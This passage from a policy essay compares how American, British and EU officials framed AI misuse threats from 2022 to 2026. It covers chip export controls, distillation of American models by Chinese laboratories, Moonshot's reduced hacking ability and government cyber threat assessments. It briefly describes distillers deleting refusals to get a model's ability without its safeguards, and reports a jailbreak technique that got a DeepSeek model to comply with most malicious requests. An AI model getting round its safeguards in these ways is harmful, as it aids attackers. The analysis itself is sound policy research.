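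Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can bring American models into the same chain. A laboratory can copy much of an American model's ability this way, but not the filters, which run on the American company's servers. It can also delete any refusals from the answers before training. If the laboratory then publishes its model's weights, the public gets some of the American model's ability without its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Beijing company Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast.

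This is a problem for the plan's approach to information security. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some risk of theft by a superpower because they fear public release more, but theft can lead to public release. A government that stole a model for its army would probably keep it secret, but a company that had learned from an American model might release the result as an ordinary product.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

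In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having deliberately reduced the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this ability had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practised tasks. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

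Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choice. With three attempts per task, the uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%. The previous model, K3, had succeeded on 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

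That difference might matter little to an attacker who can try several flaws. If real attacks succeeded as often as those in the test, and each attempt's outcome was independent, an attacker with two flaws to try would exploit at least one 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the uncut version. The small effect also suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming ability. If so, blocking answers about hacking would not be enough to stop a distiller from acquiring that skill.

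The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on three new networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, so attackers can now use a model with that level of skill without a company monitoring them.

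There is also evidence that Washington and Beijing share an interest in limiting AI hacking. Moonshot accepted lower measured hacking ability in its new Kimi model, although no agreement with Washington required it to. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the draft cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems, the same kinds of target that American officials worry about. The draft does not show that Beijing would accept joint limits, and Moonshot may have acted partly to protect its reputation.

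Moonshot's decision rests on the principle that it should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because every stronger model that an American company releases raises the level of capability that the rule lets Moonshot publish. The virology ban that Hendrycks and colleagues want would stay at a fixed level of skill. Moonshot replies that open models also help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

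How much one company's restraint helps also depends on what others publish. On Moonshot's test, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, scored 85.7%. The cuts therefore kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the better hacking tool of the two, but an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

### Whether the remedies fit together

American security now depends partly on what Moonshot decides to publish, but Moonshot is also a target of American chip controls. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. To keep chips in China away from terrorists, inspectors would need companies there to declare what they own, and a company with banned chips would have good reason not to declare them.

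Hendrycks and colleagues answer that enemies have cooperated on dangerous materials before, out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons that might otherwise have reached terrorists. They argue that if the United States treats chips like uranium, China may do the same, because neither country gains if terrorists get the chips.

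The two policies are compatible in principle, since Washington could help China guard its datacentres while refusing to sell it more chips. But Nunn–Lugar gave Russia money and equipment when the Cold War had just ended, whereas China would be accepting inspections from a competitor that was still trying to limit its supply of chips.

Other parts of the plan make this harder. A list of Chinese datacentres could help the United States choose targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect openness to make attacks less likely, because inspections could show that a datacentre runs only ordinary services. They also note that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacentres, so a list might reveal little new about the largest ones. Chinese leaders might still object to chips that stop working unless an American supplier keeps renewing permission to use them.

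Toner's criticism is more serious because it would apply even if China cooperated fully. She argues that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. They are much more realistic as a way to limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, which terrorists do not build. She also sees promise in using location checks and similar chip features to verify agreements between the United States and China. If she is right, the part of the plan that most antagonises China does the least against terrorists, and Washington would do better to defend it openly as a policy towards China.

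Chip controls have some use against terrorists for now because the best open models are so large. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model in chip memory would take 18 of them, more than the eight in Toner's basement. But an attacker could rent chips, so the customer checks in the Senate framework might help more than export controls. Smaller models will also gain the same skills in time.

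An agreement on what companies may publish might be easier to reach than one on chips, because neither country would have to reveal its chip stocks or sell chips to the other. Such an agreement would still be harder on China if its companies rely more on open releases. Barry found that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Outsiders could check compliance by testing a model while it was available only through its developer's service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports such a test, which British and American government testers ran on K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had set a deadline for publishing K3's weights 11 days after its launch, and it allowed about as long for K3.1 Pro. Testers would have that long to find any serious danger and persuade the company to hold back the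 weights.

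## Which adversary US warnings named, 2023 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues addressed terrorists and China in one plan. The US government mostly dealt with them in separate documents, which different agencies carried out under different laws. Trade rules named China from the start. A year later, President Joe Biden's domestic safety policy named people without expertise who might use AI to make weapons. Warnings about such people lost most of their standing when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

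### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. The main reasons in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) all concern the Chinese state. The bureau warned that the technology could help China's armed forces make faster decisions and build better autonomous systems, its weapons designers improve nuclear weapons and missiles, and its police watch more citizens. In the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services".

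Terrorism appears in the rule only as a legal category. The bureau also placed the chips under "anti-terrorism" controls, but these require licences for sales to states, namely Iran, Syria and North Korea.

The licensing policy also points to a rival state. The bureau would apply a presumption of denial to most applications to sell the chips to China, except that it would review case by case applications to sell chipmaking equipment to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. A Chinese university could not get case-by-case review by guarding its chips well. The bureau said that "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, made it hard for sellers to know how a buyer would use a product.

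Officials were also open about wanting a lead. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that they explained the rules with a phrase from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This was more ambitious than the lead of at least two generations in chips that the NSCAI had asked for.

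*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 controls a decisive shift and notes further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the bureau restricted those chips too, and required licences for sales to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China.

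### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after officials announced the tighter chip rules. The order applied special duties to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other examples were models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control, and the order named no attacker for either.

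Developers of these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for the models' weights, and the models' safety test results. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, they also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire and use biological weapons.

Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations for most models, but at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports on any datacentre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in 17 minutes. A well-funded university laboratory could afford to train a model at the biological threshold, so the order covered biological models far smaller than any that would matter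 in a race between great powers.

The provisions on foreign users had a less definite target. American cloud companies would have to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. Biden based these rules on a national emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and on an order that Trump had issued on 19 January 2021. The phrase "foreign malicious cyber actors" could cover criminals or spies. The reports would also have shown when Chinese companies were renting computing power they could no longer buy, so the provisions suited a government worried about China.

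*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the executive order's other biological measures. Biden asked for a report on how AI affected biological risks, with advice from AI and weapons experts. He also asked for purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA to be screened, which mainly defends against people who have to buy these materials.

Biden's requirements applied almost entirely to American AI developers, cloud companies, DNA suppliers and federal agencies. He also wanted to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors", which fits the usual link between fear of non-state actors and cooperation with rivals. His demands on companies were modest. He mostly asked for information, whereas the four senators' 2024 framework would have required developers to get a licence before releasing a dangerous model.

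### Biden's last two measures

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that dealt with both terrorists and rival states. It told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test new models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and the Energy Department to test for nuclear and radiological dangers. Intelligence agencies were to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies. The memorandum told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, so that the country would not lose ground to strategic competitors.

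In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export licensing of advanced chips to almost every country. Companies in 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most other countries faced a cap. The White House warned that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help make weapons of mass destruction, and that phrase might refer to terrorists. It then accused "countries of concern" of already misusing AI.

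The framework's rules on trained models show more clearly than that warning which adversary the department was concerned about. The department restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not restrict published weights. Published models are the easiest for a terrorist to get. A rival state would gain more from the kind of model the framework protected, a closed one more advanced than its own.

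Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rules burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class, but it kept the controls on China. That month the department also warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, and Trump signed large chip deals in the Middle East. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) describes these events as a shift from containing China to forming a bloc against it.

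### From AI safety to winning the race

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In a passage that Abiri quotes, he also accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their militaries, spy and spread propaganda. Vance named a kind of state as the adversary and recommended fewer rules for companies, much as Andreessen had in 2023.

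The administration still took biological threats seriously. In May 2025 Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy on research with dangerous pathogens. He wanted to strengthen enforcement while keeping the United States "the global leader in biotechnology". According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with weak oversight. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the order's stronger screening of synthetic DNA in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. The screening would help against a small group of attackers.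 The funding ban named China, but it had as much to do with laboratory accidents as with misuse.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, including testing whether AI systems could help with weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence.

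The AI Action Plan followed in July, with the slogan "Winning the Race" on its cover (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). The White House wanted to remove regulations, build datacentres faster, enforce chip controls more strictly and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. A short biosecurity section at the end warned that AI could give "malicious actors" new ways to make pathogens. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders and verified customers. The suppliers would share information about suspicious customers, and CAISI would test AI models for biological risks.

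"Malicious actors" could mean anyone, but screening DNA orders implies a concern with individuals and small groups. Trump's officials therefore kept much of Biden's biological policy, though they dropped the order that contained it. The first example of a dangerous model in Biden's order was one that could help non-experts make or use weapons, whereas Trump's officials left biological attackers until the end of their plan.

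Trump's policy on chips was less consistent. That same summer, the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which Phenomenal World reports angered national security experts in Washington. In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Both presidents named China as the main rival, so naming China no longer showed whether the government would block chip sales to it.

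CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, gave officials grounds to warn about either terrorists or China. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have used these figures to warn about terrorists and propose shared safeguards. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims more often than American models did. Lutnick chose to warn American customers about China, concluding that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

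### The distillation advisory of September 2026

In 2026 American officials turned their warnings to distillation by Chinese companies. AI developers had complained about it first. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. WYSU (2026) reports that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

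On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems since 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models and that the agencies considered distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation.

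The agencies were careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the extraction was "threatening U.S. technological leadership". The NSA's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, adds that better Chinese models strengthen China's "military and cyberattack capabilities". The announcement does not mention terrorists or criminals, who could also use any distilled model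 that a Chinese company published.

The agencies wanted AI companies to detect distillation, change their responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. The Next Web reports that companies were to alter answers subtly without telling the suspects, and objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why. These measures protect American models from Chinese developers but would do nothing about dangerous models that Chinese companies had already published. The agencies proposed no joint rules with Beijing.

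The Chinese adversary had also changed. In 2022, Estevez worried that China's armed forces, spies and police might use American chips. In 2026, the accused were commercial laboratories, several of them well known for publishing open models.

### Whether terrorists ever came first

| Official text | Who would do the harm | Who should respond | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | China's armed forces, spies and police | Exporters, with allied governments | Refuse most licences |
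| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Non-experts, non-state actors and foreign hackers | AI, cloud and DNA companies | Test models and report on them |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Unnamed weapon-makers, foreign spies and competitors | Federal agencies, with companies | Test models, guard secrets, adopt AI faster |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Countries of concern | Chip sellers and buyers worldwide | License and cap chip exports |
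| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Authoritarian regimes | Western governments | Regulate less |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly China, with "malicious actors" in biology | Agencies, companies and DNA suppliers | Build faster; screen DNA orders |
| DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 | Chinese developers and anyone exploiting their models | American users | Avoid Chinese models |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Six Chinese companies | American AI companies, with allies | Detect and obstruct distillation |

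Terrorists and other non-state actors were never the top concern of American AI policy as a whole. They came closest between October 2023 and January 2025, when the main federal policy for American AI developers listed first the risk that AI could help non-experts develop weapons. Trade policy named China throughout that period. It was also stricter, since exporters could go to prison for ignoring the chip rules, while AI developers mostly had to file reports.

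The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the change much earlier. It says officials' general concern about misuse in 2021 and 2022 "morphed into a focus on China", leading to the chip controls of October 2022. That may be true of the people who designed the controls, but it cannot be true of the government as a whole, because Biden's safety order listed misuse by non-experts first a year later.

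Private conversations suggest that China mattered even more than the published texts indicate. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", according to Transformer. The officials said they had calculated every move to stop China from winning. This suggests that someone who read only Executive Order 14110 would have overestimated how much terrorists mattered in the White House. But the reporters may have spoken mostly to foreign policy staff, so their account does not show that the order's biological provisions were insincere.

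Congress heard both kinds of warning in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Amodei warned there about biological weapons. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the hearings' themes, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to "AI nationalism", its term for the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests against hostile competitors. Several senators discussed the connection between American values and light regulation, and one witness warned them against adopting regulations like China's.

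### Why the balance moved

China was already prominent, so the main change to explain is the decline of the warning about non-experts. One possible explanation is the consensus about China that both parties had reached before ChatGPT was released. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces this consensus through the national security strategies of Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, both of which presented China as the greatest challenge. It dates the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*.

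He and Heeks studied how writers use and criticise the idea of an "AI cold war". They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase and reviewed 62 publications from 2024 or earlier, along with selected texts from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They conclude that securitisation largely drives the idea, because officials see AI as vital to military power and to a contest between democracy and authoritarian rule. The critics in their sample say the idea exaggerates China's abilities. One compares this with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces.

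Their method can't show how common this warning was compared with warnings about terrorists, because a search for "AI cold war" finds texts that already treat AI as a contest between states. He and Heeks also chose the policy texts by judgement, since too many used the phrase to review them all. Their evidence does show that the framing of China as a security threat was well established before 2025. That long-standing consensus can't by itself explain why domestic policy changed so suddenly in January 2025, but it does explain why warnings about China survived a change of president when Biden's safety order did not.

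The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. The release is a popular explanation for the change in warnings, and many Americans called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, but it came too late to explain the largest change. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right, so officials used DeepSeek to justify a decision they had already made.

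R1 had more influence on the warnings that followed. Before January 2025, officials mainly worried about what China might do with American chips. DeepSeek then gave them a Chinese product that Americans were downloading. CAISI's evaluation and the distillation advisory both concerned such products. R1 also gave opponents of regulation a new example of how close the competition was.

The change of administration fits the timing best. Trump revoked the safety order within hours of taking office, Vance rejected the tone of earlier AI summits within a month, and Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name within five months. But Trump's victory does not explain everything. His officials kept the screening of synthetic DNA and the testing for biological risks, which suggests that they objected more to general oversight of AI companies than to the idea that terrorists might misuse AI. They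 also relaxed some limits on chips for China, which would be surprising if they had simply shifted their focus to the Chinese threat.

### Who promoted the race

AI companies had an interest in weaker oversight, and several of them argued for it by pointing to China. *When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, traces how companies used the story of a race with China to promote the policies they favored. Liu's account of the findings, published in Transformer, draws on interviews, advertisements, testimony to Congress, submissions to government, contracts, political donations and the careers of officials.

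American technology companies were naming China as the rival well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later decided that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as face recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large military contracts.

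OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Action Plan is the most detailed example. It mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, and Abiri quotes its warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI wanted faster datacentre construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. More datacentres might well affect a race with China. The case for loosening copyright is weaker, since it depends on Chinese companies gaining a real advantage by ignoring copyright, and OpenAI would benefit from looser rules even without a race.

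Warnings about terrorists and warnings about rival states came closest to a direct clash in the 2024 campaign against California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, which was partly about what anyone might do with an unsafe model, would have made developers test their most powerful models for the risk of catastrophic harm, such as help with weapons that could kill many people. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) funded a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

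Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mainly objected that it covered large, expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Opponents had made many other arguments, including that the bill would hurt start-ups and open research, so it is hard to say how much the warning about China contributed.

Samm Sacks of New America told Liu that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was an exception in 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, and the House passed the ban in May, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

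*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's broader claim that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He and his co-authors make a strong case that American companies spread this story and stood to gain from it. He and Heeks qualify the claim slightly, adding that Beijing's complaints about a "cold war mentality" have probably helped to popularise the language too.

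The study is weaker evidence that companies influenced policy. It shows that companies invoked China and that the government then did what they wanted, but the government might have done the same anyway. The examples only cover companies that used the argument, so they can't show how often companies lobbied without it. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely fear China, and sincere people may also have financial interests. Toner makes a similar point about some people who warn of bioterrorists in the "fig leaf" accusation.

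Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses the main connections. The foundation is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, so it may welcome arguments against racing. But it also funded RAND and CSET, which Liu lists among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy of containing China, and it has close links with Anthropic. Liu was therefore criticising some of the foundation's other beneficiaries, which makes simple bias towards the foundation less likely.

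Companies' interests explain the remedies better than they explain the choice of adversary. Anthropic wanted stronger controls on chip sales, while Nvidia and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed them. Biden's officials were closer to Anthropic's view and Trump's were closer to Nvidia's, so different companies gained influence, but China remained the rival in both administrations.

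## Which adversary British and EU warnings named, 2023 to 2026

Most leading AI companies are American, and so is Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after chips, so Washington could hope to hold a rival back. Britain and the European Union had much less power to do so. In 2023 both described AI misuse with little mention of hostile states. British ministers now put state hackers first in their warnings, while the EU's main law on AI still does not name an adversary.

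### Sunak's speech of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak listed the dangers of AI in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Terrorist groups could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most extreme cases, people might lose control of AI completely. Sunak accused no government, and he attributed disinformation to criminals although British officials had associated it with Russia for years.

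His remedies were the usual ones for a warning about non-state actors. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models, and proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He defended inviting China to the summit, saying a serious strategy had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". He did not want to regulate companies quickly, because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. British testing therefore depended on companies letting officials see their models.

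### What the government knew about terrorists

The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three papers that the government published with the speech: a discussion paper, a set of scenarios for 2030 from the Government Office for Science, and an assessment that drew on intelligence. The assessment, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is the best evidence of what officials thought terrorists could do.

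The assessors thought generative AI could help terrorists with propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment, fundraising, weapons development and planning. But they said dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using AI for sophisticated physical attacks. In British intelligence reports, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%. A terrorist might get good instructions from a chatbot and still be unable to buy the materials or equipment. The assessors also noted that such barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster.

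The assessment rated cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and abuse images as both the most likely and the most harmful risks until 2025. It said criminals would probably adopt AI about as fast as everyone else, with a few adopting it early. Sunak's speech put weapons and terrorists first. He may have been ordering the dangers by how bad they could become, which is defensible for a prime minister. But someone who heard only the speech would have thought terrorists were more capable than the assessment supported.

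The assessors' caution has held up fairly well. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds that language models make some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that they significantly improve terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. This describes what terrorists have managed so far, but the models of 2026 can give much better laboratory guidance than those of 2023.

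The assessment omits hostile states partly because it excluded military uses of generative AI, and with them many of the ways a state might use it to do harm. Its section on "threat actors" covered criminals, terrorists, activists and lone individuals. The omission does not mean that British intelligence agencies thought rival states harmless.

The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* is vaguer about who might misuse AI. It refers to "bad actors" and "less sophisticated threat actors", and mentions terrorism only in passing, as a reason someone might tell an AI system to reduce human control. It acknowledges that studies had not yet established whether AI models helped would-be weapon-makers more than a web search. It comes closest to naming hostile states when it warns that AI companies would need far better security to stop "the most well-resourced actors"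 from stealing models. Elsewhere, it presents countries mainly as participants in a collective action problem, in which each may underinvest in safety when much of the harm would fall on others.

### Bletchley with China in the room

The UK Government named non-state actors as the adversary before its 2023 summit began. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction for participants, said that the meeting would deal with misuse and loss of control, and that countries needed to discuss how to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the session on misuse agreed that the latest models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired another session, where participants worried that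 nobody could withdraw an open model once its developer had released it.

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement by 28 countries and the EU, warns of "potential intentional misuse", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of serious or even catastrophic harm. It names no culprit. But China, the United States and the other signatories promised to study the risks together and to build policies based on them, which suggests that the chief culprit they had in mind was not one of themselves.

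In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank reported that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed limited to non-state attackers, whereas many specialists in Washington worried mainly about Chinese espionage. He thought the hosts could hardly invite China in order to rise above strategic competition and then let the meeting become an argument between rivals. He expected agreement on biological weapons to be much easier, because every country present except Israel belonged to the treaty that bans them.

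Cooperation with China also had limits that the declaration does not show. Britain was willing to describe the dangers together with China, but it planned to test models with friendly countries. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies agreed to work together on testing new models for dangers to national security and the public. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries, not including China, and none of the companies was Chinese. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests".

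Other British officials were naming China at the same time. In March 2023 Sunak's government called it an "epoch-defining challenge" in its review of foreign and defence policy. Later in the month of the summit, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used the same phrase when it published its annual review. NCSC officials also warned of a rise in state-aligned groups and of AI as a risk to British elections. So the British government as a whole never feared only terrorists and criminals. In 2023 it covered hostile states in its security documents rather than in its AI safety documents.

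### From the Safety Institute to the Security Institute

Labour won the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* first lists "state-sponsored hackers" who were using AI to write malicious code and find weaknesses in computer systems. It then lists criminals who used deepfakes for fraud and people who used AI to plan violence, though the word "terrorist" does not appear in the speech.

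Kyle had changed his remedies less than his list. The institute would continue to test whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to study loss of control. It gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child abuse. In the UK Government's press release about the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The government named no foreign state in the release.

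Kyle differed more from Sunak in how he spoke about other countries. Sunak had wanted a global understanding of the risks, while Kyle wanted "the democratic world rallying together" to keep its lead in AI. He told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed, and to share the results with allies without publishing them. He had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek at the start of the speech and praised American companies for taking security seriously, so his audience could guess that he had Chinese models in mind.

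Some critics saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign of a larger shift. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the American research group AI Now Institute, argued that it signalled a new interest in using advanced AI for defence and national security. The government presented the partnership as a way to assess the risks of such models. Both could be true, since a laboratory that learns what a model can do for an attacker also learns what it could do for the British armed forces.

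### The cyber threat assessments

The NCSC had compared the adversaries more systematically a year before Kyle's speech. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, sorted attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each over two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Attackers | Phishing and other deception | Malware and other tools | Expected result |
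|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Best placed to use AI in advanced operations |
| Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Gain in deception and stealing data; pass tools on to novices |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, petty criminals, activists | Significant uplift, from a low base | Moderate uplift, from a low base | More successful break-ins to accounts and devices |

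The analysts expected AI to help the least skilled attackers most with simple tasks, such as writing a convincing email. They judged that states were best placed to use it for the hardest tasks, because states had the expertise and perhaps enough stolen or home-made malware to train a model on. A minister could accurately cite this assessment in a warning about either petty criminals or China. The analysts also linked the two threats, because they expected skilled groups to sell AI tools to anyone who would pay.

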